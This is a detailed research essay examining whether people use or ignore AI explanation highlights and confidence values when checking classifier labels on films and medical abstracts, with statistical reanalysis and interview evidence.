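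Some of the gain from highlights alone may have come from general suspicion. Sensitivity, calculated from the averages with the formulas above, rose from 0.48 to 0.60, but the criterion also moved from −0.64 to −0.54, so people became a little less willing to say "yes" to anything. With both aids, sensitivity was 0.73 and the criterion was −0.59. Recall was 83% with both aids and 80% with highlights alone, perhaps because confidence values reassured people about correct labels. But recall didn't differ significantly between the interfaces, so the difference could be chance.

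Qu and colleagues suggest that confidence values helped people decide how to use the highlights, as a quick check when confidence was high and as a reason for doubt when it was low. The usage logs offer some support for this, since participants divided their highlighting less evenly among the genres when they could see confidence values.

The researchers also calculated a normalized accuracy, which rose from 45.5% with no aid to 60.9% with both. For each set of ten films, they gave the worst of the four workers 0% and the best 100%, and placed the others in between. This adjusts for some sets being harder than others, but it exaggerates small differences. If four workers get 5, 6, 6 and 7 films right, their normalized scores are 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. The 15-point rise therefore doesn't mean 15 more correct decisions per hundred.

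Participants took about 45 seconds per film with every interface, so the benefit required no extra time. They also rated the task as easier when they had either aid.

### Were highlights most useful for difficult genres?

In a follow-up analysis, the researchers looked at each of the 16 genres separately. Participants did best on films with "animation" among the predicted genres (71% correct) and worst on those with "mystery" (40%). The aids seemed to help most with the hardest genres. For "period piece", meaning a film set in the past, accuracy was 38% with no aid, 51% with highlights and 52% with both aids. For all other films, accuracy rose only from 60% to 64% with both.

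The researchers propose that the highlights taught people what "period piece" means. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The extra benefit was significant at the 5% level for only one of the 16 genres, and about one such result would be expected by chance. The other three of the four hardest genres showed the same pattern, but not significantly.

The mix of right and wrong labels may also explain part of the pattern. Half of the labels were wrong in each block of ten films, but not necessarily within each genre. The classifier for "period piece" had an F1 of only 0.25, so most of the films it selected may have had a wrong label. People who usually click "yes" will score below 50% on such films, and an aid that helps them reject wrong labels will raise their score more than it does in other genres. If 92% of these films had a wrong label, the acceptance rates for the whole study would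 produce an accuracy of 38% with no aid, as observed, and 44% with both aids. Participants reached 52% with both aids, so on this assumption the mix of labels would account for a little under half of the gain.

### What the medical result can rule out

In the medical study, accuracy was 60.0% without aids and 63.1% with both, and none of the differences in accuracy, precision, recall or agreement rate was significant. The study was too small to show that the aids don't work for medical topics.

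Thirty people judged 12 abstracts with each interface, which makes 360 judgements per condition. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then roughly:

√(0.600 × 0.400/360 + 0.631 × 0.369/360) ≈ 0.036

The standard error is 3.6 percentage points, larger than the measured gain of 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 10, so it easily includes the film study's gain of 4.5 points. This calculation again treats the judgements as independent. A model that allows for differences between people, like the one the researchers used, might narrow the interval somewhat.

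If the aids did raise accuracy by 4.5 points, a study of this size would have had about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80%, a common target, would take about 1,800 judgements per interface, or 150 people judging 12 abstracts with each one. The film study had 2,000 judgements per interface. The studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis had 309 participants on average. The medical study had 30, but they also gave detailed interviews, which would be hard to do with hundreds of people.

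The number of people needed varies widely between tasks. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), which describes software for running such experiments, used results from two datasets to estimate the sample size needed to detect differences in accuracy among six conditions. It estimated 154 for a credit dataset and 22,395 for the RCDV dataset. A small pilot on the actual documents is therefore a better guide to sample size than the number of people in another study.

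Participants' impressions changed far more than their decisions. On 7-point scales, their average confidence rose from 3.70 without aids to 5.17 with both aids, and their average rating of how understandable the predictions were rose from 3.28 to 5.33. Both increases were significant. But participants still accepted 46% of the wrong labels, compared with 48% without aids, so an evaluator who relied on the questionnaire would have reported a clear success despite little change in decisions.

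Decisions also took longer, averaging 120 seconds instead of 105. Several participants said in interviews that they had spent time working out how the aids behaved or checking their own answers against them. Decision time alone doesn't show whether an aid helps. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a source document. Retrieved passages and AI-written explanations both made them faster than having only the document, but the written explanations also made them worse at spotting wrong answers.

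### Do the two studies disagree?

Only one of the two results was significant, but the estimated gains differ by just 1.4 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so the two studies could easily have measured the same effect. The signal detection figures are also similar. With both aids, sensitivity in the medical study rose from 0.52 to 0.69, while the criterion hardly changed.

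Gains may still be smaller in medicine because fewer readers know the subject. Most people know enough about films to see that an insurance agent has nothing to do with crime, but a highlighted sentence about plasma is less help to a reader who doesn't know that plasma is part of the blood. Only eight of the 30 participants had studied biomedical science.

The definitions on the screen may also have mattered. The medical interface showed definitions with and without the aids, while film participants saw only the names of the genres. If highlights helped film participants partly by showing them what a genre meant, medical participants had less need for that help.

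The medical participants were also more careful to begin with. They spent more than twice as long on each document and accepted 48% of the wrong labels without any aid, compared with 66% in the film study, so there were fewer easy mistakes to prevent. The film task may also have favoured the aids because participants had two or three genres to check and could use the aids to find the weakest one, whereas a medical abstract had only one topic.

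These explanations are hard to separate because the subject, the participants and the definitions all changed at once. The medical study also tested highlights only together with confidence values. A clear gain would not have shown which of the two caused it, and harm from one could have hidden a benefit from the other. Testing whether highlights work requires at least one interface with highlights alone, and preferably all four combinations of highlights and confidence values, as in the film study.

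### When wrong labels are rare

A 50% error rate may have been realistic for these classifiers. If each genre label is right 70% of the time, two independent labels are both right only 49% of the time. But a better system makes fewer mistakes, and people tend to miss things they rarely encounter.

The clearest evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. About 1% of all cases in that period had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. The setting also changed, so the higher proportion of cancers may not explain the whole difference.

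Telling people the proportion doesn't remove the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51% of them, although they knew the proportion. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

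The same thing can happen when the rare event is a machine's mistake. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), 208 people looked for a letter T among similar shapes while a simulated AI drew a box around any T it had supposedly found. Sometimes the box contained the wrong shape and there was no T anywhere. People could spot this error by looking inside the box, and they almost always spotted it when the AI was right half the time. They spotted it significantly less often when the AI was right 95% of the time, although each person then saw only two such errors.

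Participants in the North Carolina studies therefore probably caught a larger share of wrong labels than users of a more accurate system would. None of these experiments tested highlights, so they don't show whether highlights would also help less when the system is more accurate.

How much checking helps also depends on the error rate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the decision to follow an AI as signal detection, and concludes that a tendency to accept its advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person. Suppose a film service had 1,000 labels, 900 of them right, and its users accepted right and wrong labels at the same rates as the film participants. With no aid, they would reject 34 of the 100 wrong labels and 171 of the 900 right ones, for an accuracy of 76%. With both aids, they would reject 41 wrong labels and 152 right ones, for an accuracy of 79%. If they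 accepted every label, their accuracy would be 90%.

With highlights alone, users would catch 41 wrong labels and reject 180 right ones, making them very slightly less accurate than with no aid. The small drop in recall that causes this may be due to chance, but it shows why an evaluator can't assume that a gain in accuracy on a test where half the labels are wrong will hold in a working system. The evaluator has to weight the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels by how often the system is wrong, and by how much worse it is for a user to keep an irrelevant document than to lose a relevant one.

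## Detecting that an explanation was ignored

Participants in the film study accepted 59% of the wrong genres even with highlights, but that figure alone isn't enough to tell how many ignored the highlights. The usual measures, roughly from weakest to strongest, are whether people opened the explanation, how long it stayed on screen, where they moved their mouse or looked, what they reported afterwards, and whether their decisions changed when researchers removed or replaced the explanation.

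The weaker measures are better at showing that an explanation was ignored than that it was used. Someone who never opened an explanation can't have used it, but someone who opened it may still have ignored it.

### Whether people opened it

Many interfaces show supporting material only after a click or a hover, which a log can record. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the answers' references. On every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

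How often people open explanations or sources varies widely with the setting. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) reports that 24 users of a tutoring program opened the explanation for three quarters of the hints they received, on average. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary. Most of those visitors probably weren't trying to check anything, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often people check a label they doubt.

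Clicks are also hard to interpret when they do occur. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for assessing fairness, found no correlation between usage logs and how well people understood the tool. Curious users and confused users both hovered and clicked a lot. Some users moved quickly through the tutorial because they were overconfident.

### How long the highlights were on

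In the film study, coloured highlighting appeared only after a participant clicked on a genre, and a "hide" button removed it. In the two versions that offered highlighting, participants had it turned on 61% to 62% of the time, or roughly 28 of the about 45 seconds they spent on each film. Qu and colleagues call this heavy use.

Participants used the control heavily, but this doesn't show that they used the evidence. A participant could click once, leave the colours on, and read the whole plot without caring which sentences were coloured. The average also hides how use varied between people. It could mean that everyone had the highlights on for 61% of the time, or that 61% of participants never turned them off and the other 39% ignored them completely by never turning them on.

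The mouse data are even harder to interpret. Participants had the mouse over the plot 48% of the time with no aid and 49% with confidence values, but only 31% with highlights and 30% with both. Qu and colleagues explain that the genre buttons were outside the plot, so clicking on them drew the mouse away. This is a better explanation than assuming that the mouse follows the eyes, which would mean people looked at the text less when the interface highlighted parts of it. The drop is about eight seconds per film, and during that time a participant could have been reading a highlighted sentence with the mouse on a button.

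The best sign of deliberate use in these logs is how people divided their highlighting time among the genres. Qu and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is highest when the time is evenly split. It fell from 0.894 with highlights alone to 0.834 when confidence values were also present. If the unit is bits, that is like moving from a 69–31 split to about 73–27 for a film with two genres. People who clicked at random would not have responded to the confidence values, so at least some participants were choosing what to inspect. But they could have chosen a genre without reading the highlighted sentences or using them in a decision.

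A closer analysis could test whether participants who turned on the highlights for a wrong genre were more likely to reject it. Even a strong link wouldn't show that the highlights led them to reject it, because participants who turn on highlights may also read more carefully.

### How long people spent on explanations

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, August 2025) reports an online study designed to compare ways of presenting explanations. The researchers had assumed that participants would read the explanations, but found that people spent little time on them.

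Participants saw a table of facts about a university student, such as grades, credits and tuition debt, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Each person judged 15 students, and the AI was right about 11 of them. The analysis covers 283 people in four groups, one of which saw only the suggestion. The other three also saw which facts had mattered most, shown as coloured entries in the table, a bar chart or text.

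Spillner and colleagues measured attention partly by timing the final choice. In 44.8% of cases, participants took less than five seconds. That time included reading the suggestion and clicking an answer, so they spent even less time on the explanation itself.

For the other measure, one explanation contained an instruction to choose the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants who received it, 87% did not follow the instruction. The participants who did not follow it all passed an ordinary attention check in the questionnaire after the tasks, and participants overall were about as accurate as people in an earlier laboratory session. The researchers therefore concluded that they had taken the task seriously without reading every explanation in detail.

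The 87% figure probably overstates how often people skip explanations. The trap was in the easiest case, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read the explanation. Some may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer that the data contradicted. The trap appeared only in a second round of the study, which tested the text and the bar chart, so it provides no evidence about highlighting.

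Disagreement with the AI strongly predicted attention. When the AI agreed with their first choice, participants took 54% as long over their final choice as when it disagreed. Compared with no explanation, they took 1.9 times as long with highlights, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text, though much of this may be the time it takes to read more material. People who had taken longer over their first choice also took longer over their final choice. Experience with AI and knowledge of the subject made no significant difference to the time.

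When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer in 43% of cases. Compared with no explanation, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and a bar chart by 4.9. These are odds ratios, although the paper describes them as making people "6.5x as likely" and "4.9x as likely" to switch. If 40% of people would switch without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise that to 81%, about doubling the likelihood. The 6.5 also applies only to people with no experience of AI. For people with experience, the same statistical model implies a ratio of about 1.8.

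Highlights multiplied the odds by 1.5, but the effect was not significant (confidence interval 0.6 to 3.4). People spent longer when the table was coloured but did not clearly decide differently. We would expect this if they looked at the colours and then disregarded them, but the interval is wide enough to include a large effect in favour of the AI. The comparison with the other formats is also uncertain because the second round used a different AI model.

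The longer people spent making their first choice on their own, the less often they switched, but time spent on the final choice did not significantly predict switching. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the time someone spends looking at an explanation shows whether it influenced them.

### Where the mouse and the eyes went

Mouse position is easy to record. *AdSight* (2025) describes it as a reasonable proxy for gaze, especially on pages of search results. It is less reliable as a measure of what people took in from a text. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 62 people who wrote announcements and similar posts with a chatbot's help. Afterwards, the participants answered 1,187 multiple-choice questions about facts in their own drafts. The researchers tried to predict from mouse and keyboard logs which facts each person would recognise.

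Each score is how often the predictions ranked a recognised fact above an unrecognised one, so guessing would give 50%. Mouse movements strictly inside the box around the relevant text gave 52.8%, and including movements near the text raised this to 77.9%. A model using conventional statistics, such as time on screen, scrolling and clicks, reached 62.3%, which was worse than the 65.0% from a model given the text and the task but no data on what the person had done. The full system reached 81.2% by tracking how people returned to, edited and checked each fact over time. The film study's measure, the share of time with the mouse over the plot, is much closer to the conventional statistics than to the full system. Recognising a fact afterwards also doesn't show that it affected a decision.

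Eye-tracking shows more directly what people looked at. *Desirable Unfamiliarity* (2025) recorded eye movements while people read dictated text with some words highlighted by one of two methods. Fixation measures rose more from unhighlighted to highlighted words when RAKE, a keyword extractor, chose the highlights than when the other method did, and the paper concludes that RAKE guided reading more effectively. But keywords tend to be longer and rarer than other words, and readers look longer at such words anyway. A fairer test would compare the same words with and without highlighting.

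People may look at an explanation without changing their decisions. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tracked the eyes of 16 hospital staff as they accepted or declined six suggested changes to a shift plan. In one version, each suggestion came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". With reasons, the median share of viewing time on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share on the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without.

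Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured people and replaced their own checking. That may be right, but extra text takes time to read even if it has no other effect, and the eye-tracking data combined the suggestions and the reasons into one area. The planners may also have read the reasons, agreed with them and accepted what they would have accepted anyway.

Researchers without an eye-tracker can track reading by hiding all the text except a small window around the pointer. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) piloted this method for longer texts. Of 68 people who answered a survey, 20 mentioned the tracking, and seven of them complained that it slowed their reading. Others liked it, some because the small window helped them focus. The method would work poorly for testing highlights, because it hides the colours until the pointer is already next to them.

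### What people report

Researchers can ask users directly how much an explanation mattered. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, participants ranked the loan details, the AI's information and the explanation by their importance to the final choice. Ranking the explanation last doesn't show that a participant ignored it, because one item has to come last even for someone who used all three. Someone who ignored the explanation could also rank it highly because it seems like something a careful person would use.

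Self-reports are most useful for finding people who never noticed the explanation. Three of the 16 hospital staff missed the reasons, which the eye-tracking averages would not have shown. Self-reports are less reliable about what people understood. Mei and colleagues' participants were confident in a third of their wrong answers, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) found that people rated empty explanations as highly as useful ones.

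Users' reported trust can change without a change in their behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that compared a chatbot's claims with evidence from research papers. The 26 researchers in the study trusted the chatbot less with this interface than with ordinary citations, but they edited its text in much the same way. They valued checking the claims in principle, but time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface made it difficult.

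### Removing or replacing the highlights

If people ignore an explanation, removing it shouldn't change their decisions. *HoT* (2025) made this comparison with 63 students, who checked AI answers with or without highlights on the supporting facts. Students with highlights took nearly 25% less time and were more inclined to believe an answer was right. They correctly judged 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones. These students evidently didn't ignore the highlights, but they may have used the highlighted facts or just found an answer with highlights more convincing.

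Replacing the highlights with random ones can separate these possibilities. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), recommends a baseline without explanations and, for comparative studies, one with other explanations, such as random ones. A second survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), justifies the approach by noting that even meaningless explanations can improve people's opinion of a system.

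Suppose an evaluator has a set of wrong labels like "mortality" on the abstract about suicide survivors. Without highlights, people accept 60% of them. One group then sees sensible highlights, which colour sentences that mention death. Another sees the same number of coloured sentences, in the same shades, but chosen at random, so that the brightest might describe how the researchers recorded the interviews. These invented results would point to different responses:

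| No highlights | Sensible highlights | Random highlights | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | People ignored the highlights |
| 60% | 60% | 45% | People counted the random highlights against the label |
| 60% | 45% | 60% | People used the sensible highlights to spot errors and ignored the random ones |
| 60% | 45% | 45% | Any colouring made people more suspicious |
| 60% | 75% | 75% | Any colouring reassured people |

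In the second row, people must have been looking at the highlights, because they reacted to the random ones. Acceptance staying at 60% with the sensible highlights therefore doesn't show that people ignored them. Those highlights probably confirmed what people already thought.

The evaluator should run the same test on correct labels. If random highlights also reduce acceptance there, say from 80% to 65%, people are treating a puzzling highlight as a sign of error whether or not there is one. A measure of attention helps to interpret the first row by separating people who never looked at the colours from those who looked and still decided the same way, who probably disregarded them. Even so, some who looked may have invented a reason for a random highlight and accepted a label they would have accepted anyway, which their decisions alone can't reveal.

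Randomly chosen highlights can be sensible by chance. If an abstract has ten sentences and three of them are sensible highlights, three sentences picked at random will include at least one of the sensible ones 71% of the time. The evaluator can avoid this by picking only from the other seven. It also helps to show the random highlights to a separate group, because people who see several senseless highlights may learn to ignore all highlights.

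### When an unchanged average is misleading

A small study will often find no significant difference, so it can easily produce the result in the first row by accident. With 100 judgements of wrong labels in each version and 60% acceptance in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −14 to +14 points, which nearly includes the 15-point drop in the example. With the medical study's 180 judgements of wrong labels per interface, the margin would still be about 10 points either way.

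To conclude that people ignored the highlights, an evaluator has to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, and then show that the true difference is probably one of them. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this when they tested whether written explanations of energy forecasts improved judgements, although their judges were language models. They counted any difference within about five percentage points either way as no practical effect, and required a 95% probability that the true effect was within that range. In one comparison with 360 judgements, the difference wasn't significant, but that probability was only 35%.

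For the highlight test, suppose the true difference is zero and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of showing that it is under five points. A standard equivalence test would need about 1,650 judgements of wrong labels per version. It would need more if each person judges many documents, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

Even in a large sample, opposite effects can cancel out, as when a puzzling highlight turns some readers against a label and leads others to invent a reason for it. Comparing the results document by document can reveal some of these effects. Suppose 50 people judge each document in each version. If they ignore the highlights, acceptance of a single document will typically differ by about 10 points by chance. If the highlights raise acceptance by 15 points for half of the documents and lower it by 15 for the other half, the average won't change, but the typical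 difference will grow to about 18 points. This method fails when readers of the same document react in opposite ways. Asking for a decision before and after the highlights appear would catch those readers, but it would make them commit to an answer before seeing the highlights.

People may also pay more or less attention in a study than they would elsewhere. In the film study, a video explained the colours just before participants used them, which few search services would do. But paid participants may rush through documents that a doctor looking for evidence would read closely. A search service could test this by leaving out the highlights for a random share of its users and recording which documents each group keeps. It would still need people to check a sample of the labels, because its logs don't show which ones were wrong.

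## Asking readers why they set the highlights aside

Logs and experiments can show that highlights made no difference to a decision, but rarely why. Qu and colleagues therefore ended each session of the 2023 medical study with an interview. Most of the 30 participants said they had used the highlights in some way. Those who described setting them aside gave several reasons, not all of which involved failing to understand the highlighted sentences.

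### How the interviews worked

The moderator asked about each interface in the order the participant had used them, starting with general strategy. For highlights and confidence values, the moderator also asked whether the participant had used each feature, what they had hoped to get from it, how it had helped them decide, and what difficulties it had caused.

The moderator then showed participants up to four articles from each interface and asked them to explain the answers they had given. Where possible, the four included a correct label they had accepted, a correct label they had rejected, a wrong label they had accepted, and a wrong label they had rejected. The moderator didn't say which answers were right. People who learn that they got an article wrong are likely to blame a strange highlight.

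Seeing the articles again made participants less dependent on memory. But the researchers chose the articles by whether the answer was right, not by whether the highlights were odd, so an interview could include no puzzling highlights. Half of the participants had also used the highlights first, then spent about 20 minutes judging another 12 articles without them before anyone asked what they had thought of the highlights.

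All three researchers independently read the answers of three participants and then agreed on four themes: general strategies, use of the two aids, difficulties with the aids, and reasons for wrong decisions. One researcher then coded all 30 interviews, adding codes within these themes as new points came up. The paper gives no figure for agreement with a second coder, so the counts depend on one person's interpretation of the answers.

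### How highlights entered reading, learning and deciding

Fifteen participants preferred to read with the highlights on and 18 with them off. That adds up to 33, so at least three people expressed both preferences. Sixteen said the highlights affected how they read. Some started with the coloured sentences, some spent longer on them, and some read nothing else. Eleven said they read faster as a result, although the average time per article was longer with the aids than without. The eleven may still have been right, since others could have slowed down, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat such remarks as measurements.

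Sixteen participants used the highlights to learn about an unfamiliar topic. One worked out from the highlighted sentences that "plasma" was a good sign of hematology. Others looked up unfamiliar terms because they appeared in a highlighted sentence.

23 participants used the highlights to double-check a judgement they had already made, and 25 used them to question the system's prediction. At least 18 must have done both. One participant described relying on the highlights to make a decision when very unsure.

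Someone who reads with the highlights off may therefore still use them, by reaching a decision from the plain abstract and then turning on the colours to check it. The colours can't have influenced that first reading. If the 25 who questioned the system described their behaviour accurately, at most five of the 30 ignored the highlights throughout. People mostly ignored the highlights selectively, using them for some articles and setting them aside for others.

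### The reasons readers gave

Participants P9 and P17 avoided the highlights when the confidence value was low. One explained that "the system itself is not sure and does not deserve using." Qu and colleagues call this counterproductive, because the highlighted sentence may still be the most relevant one in a borderline article. A low confidence value is also a reason to check the label more closely. Both participants set the highlights aside before looking at them, so the reason can't have been that the sentences made no sense.

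Ten participants lost trust after seeing mistakes in the highlights. P5 complained that a highlighted passage contained relevant keywords but "does not make sense." P27 was confused and "stopped using the system after I found it made obvious mistakes."

Twelve participants believed that a stronger colour meant more keywords related to the topic, but a single word can be enough to produce a strong colour. A reader who expected more keywords would see a strongly coloured sentence with only one relevant word and reasonably conclude that something had gone wrong. Qu and colleagues don't report how many of these twelve were among the ten who lost trust. The misunderstanding could have caused some of that loss, in which case improving the colour key might help more than improving the classifier.

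The most common complaint, from 18 participants, was that the system gave them almost no help with borderline articles. These articles tend to have few highlights, so the problem is too little explanation rather than readers ignoring it.

### Checking the later claim against the interviews

The 2024 sentence about participants ignoring highlights they couldn't understand evidently refers to the 2023 medical study and not to the film study, because Qu and colleagues cite the same study elsewhere for its use of exit interviews. The 2023 paper doesn't count such participants. These are the remarks that come closest:

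| Participant | What they described | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| P5 | A highlighted passage with keywords that made no sense | Lost trust |
| P9 and P17 | A low confidence value | Avoided the highlights |
| P22 | A highlighted medical term they couldn't understand | Searched for its meaning |
| P27 | Confusion and obvious mistakes | Stopped using the system |
| P30 | Highly influential sentences that made no sense | Concluded that the system was wrong |

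P27's response comes closest to supporting the claim, because P27 was confused and then stopped using the system. But P27 blamed mistakes, and recognising a mistake usually requires some idea of what the system was doing. Still, mistakes are hard to distinguish from highlights a reader doesn't understand, because a justified highlight can look like a mistake to someone who can't see the reason for it. P27 may have seen the kind of highlight that the 2024 paper describes.

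P30 did the opposite, giving the senseless highlight a great deal of weight by treating it as proof of an error. P22 treated the unfamiliar term as a reason to find out more. An interface team that relied on the 2024 sentence alone would expect all three participants to ignore the highlight.

The 2023 paper describes people ignoring unfamiliar terms in the abstracts to save time, but they were using the plain interface, which had no highlights.

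The researchers may still have heard participants say what the 2024 paper reports, since they had the recordings and a published paper can include only a few remarks. If they used a code for this reason, it would appear in the full codebook, which they placed in an online appendix. The published interviews show at most that some participants lost trust in highlights that seemed wrong or senseless, and that at least one then stopped using the system. The 2024 paper also cites the study as evidence that puzzling explanations can reduce trust, which is much better supported because ten participants described losing trust.

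### What 30 recollections can establish

Interviewing 30 readers is a good way to find out which reasons exist. If one reader in ten would mention a particular reason, the chance that at least one of the 30 will mention it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

They are much less useful for estimating how common a reason is. Even if the participants were a random sample of readers, ten out of 30 would be compatible with a true share from about 17% to 53%, and two out of 30 with a share from about 1% to 22%. The real uncertainty is larger because the participants were mostly people from one university with graduate training.

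The number of people who mention a reason can also differ from the number who acted on it. The moderator asked everyone about difficulties, but the questions listed in the paper don't include whether participants had ever failed to see why a sentence was highlighted. Some may have had that experience but not thought of it during the interview. Others may have been reluctant to tell a moderator that they had ignored a feature the study was about.

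Recollections are weakest as evidence of causes. A participant who was tired and found an abstract difficult might later say that the highlights made no sense, even though they had barely looked at them. Spillner and colleagues found that many people barely read explanations. People who skip a text can't accurately report whether it was understandable. To show that incomprehension makes people ignore highlights, a researcher would need evidence that the same readers set aside puzzling highlights more often than clear ones, which the interviews don't provide.

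### When reading an explanation isn't worth the effort

On a rival account, people skip explanations when they see no clear benefit in reading them. Readers might then ignore a highlight they could understand, because they are already sure of the answer or don't much mind being wrong.

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability*, a 2020 study of email classification, mention this possibility and cite Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, as the source. Kulesza and colleagues also mention it only in passing, in a review of earlier work. They draw on a theory called the Attention Investment Model, which predicts that people will use a demanding explanation only if they expect the benefits to outweigh the costs and risks. Their example of people losing interest in explanations comes from Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012),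 in *Are Explanations Always Important?*

Bunt and colleagues studied low-cost intelligent systems that people already used in daily life. The 21 people they interviewed tended to expect too little benefit from an explanation to justify the effort of viewing it. Another 14 people kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

That is good evidence that people seldom want explanations from everyday software, but weaker evidence that they ignore explanations already on the screen, especially when their task is to check a label. Someone who has never wondered why an app recommended a song might still read a highlighted sentence carefully when asked whether an article is about mortality. Like the claim about puzzling highlights, the rival account became broader as later papers cited it.

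Better evidence comes from experiments that directly varied the effort required and the reward for a correct answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers argue that people choose whether to accept the AI's answer, check it, or ignore it and do the task alone. In easy mazes, explanations didn't reduce overreliance compared with showing only the AI's answer. In harder mazes they did, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more, and people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

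A simplified version of the account says that a reader will study a highlight if

Δp × V > c

Here Δp is how much the highlight raises the chance of a right answer, V is what a right answer is worth to the reader, and c is the cost of the effort. Suppose studying a highlight takes 10 seconds, the reader values their time at $12 an hour, and the highlight raises the chance of a right answer by five percentage points. The effort costs about 3.3 cents, so a right answer has to be worth at least 67 cents for the effort to be worthwhile. If the highlight is puzzling, studying it might take 20 seconds and raise the chance by only one point. A right answer would then have to be worth more than $6.

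The rival account therefore partly covers incomprehension as a reason for ignoring highlights, since a puzzling highlight takes more effort to study and helps less. P9 and P17 also fit the account, because they expected little benefit from highlights when the system was unsure. So do the participants in Spillner and colleagues' study, who hurried when the AI agreed with them. Hurrying didn't obviously make them less accurate. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20 seconds, though harder cases probably took longer.

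The two accounts differ on what would happen if right answers became more valuable. Readers who had thought a highlight wasn't worth the effort should start to study it, but those who can't see why "fit" predicts a negative review may try harder and still fail, because the reason lies in thousands of other reviews, not in the text on the screen. Mazes don't test this, since anyone willing to make the effort can follow the suggested path and see whether it leads out. The medical study doesn't test it either, because every participant received $30 regardless of their answers.

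One remark in Kulesza and colleagues' own study combines both accounts. They gave 17 people paper sheets explaining why a music recommender had chosen up to eight songs for them. One participant received sheets that described the recommender's reasoning accurately but incompletely. She said she probably should have looked more at the sheet about why a song was chosen, and thought it could have been useful, but she was "still trying to grasp and understand this whole thing." She saw a possible benefit but didn't get it because the explanation was too difficult.

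Distrust can also arise when people think an explanation is worth the effort. Another participant's sheets grossly simplified how the recommender worked, explaining each choice with a single feature, and he or she couldn't understand why they kept mentioning loudness. The three lowest trust scores in the study came from people who received these simplified sheets, but their group also gave the most favourable ratings of benefit relative to effort. Each group had only four or five people. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that users may disregard explanations they distrust, but they didn't measure whether anyone did.

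### Thinking aloud

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by asking people to say what they are thinking as they work. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues did this in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (2007) with 13 students with no computer science background. A classifier had sorted emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, into four folders. The students saw the emails on paper and had to decide whether each was in the right folder and suggest how to improve the predictions.

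Each email came with one of three kinds of explanation. One gave the rule that had decided the folder, such as a rule based on the sender's address. Another listed the words that had counted most for the folder and words that had counted against it. The last showed a similar email from the same folder and highlighted important words the two shared.

The students criticised the explanations freely. Of roughly 500 coded remarks, 161 suggested changing the explanation or the system's reasoning, and another 100 were negative but suggested nothing. More than half of the suggested improvements were to use different features, usually by adding or removing words. One student called "day", "soon" and "listed" "incredibly arbitrary keywords." Only 41 remarks expressed confusion, while 85 showed understanding.

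These students saw words that made little sense to them, and they responded by arguing with the explanation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that people ignore what they can't understand, because the students had little opportunity to do so. Stumpf and colleagues had told them that the team wanted their help to get the predictions working as well as possible. That job required them to comment on strange keywords that users of a search service could ignore. The study shows that people can spot and correct odd explanations when asked, but not how often they would do so on their own.

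Thinking aloud revealed some misunderstandings that a later interview might have missed. The list of words that counted against the folder confused several students, and nobody said anything positive about it. The North Carolina highlights leave out this kind of evidence, but the Enron study suggests that simply adding it could confuse readers in a new way. Another student complained that a similarity explanation had "points" as its only keyword. The classifier had used all the words in the emails, but the explanation showed only the most important ones that both emails shared. The student could easily have blamed the classifier for this fault in the explanation.

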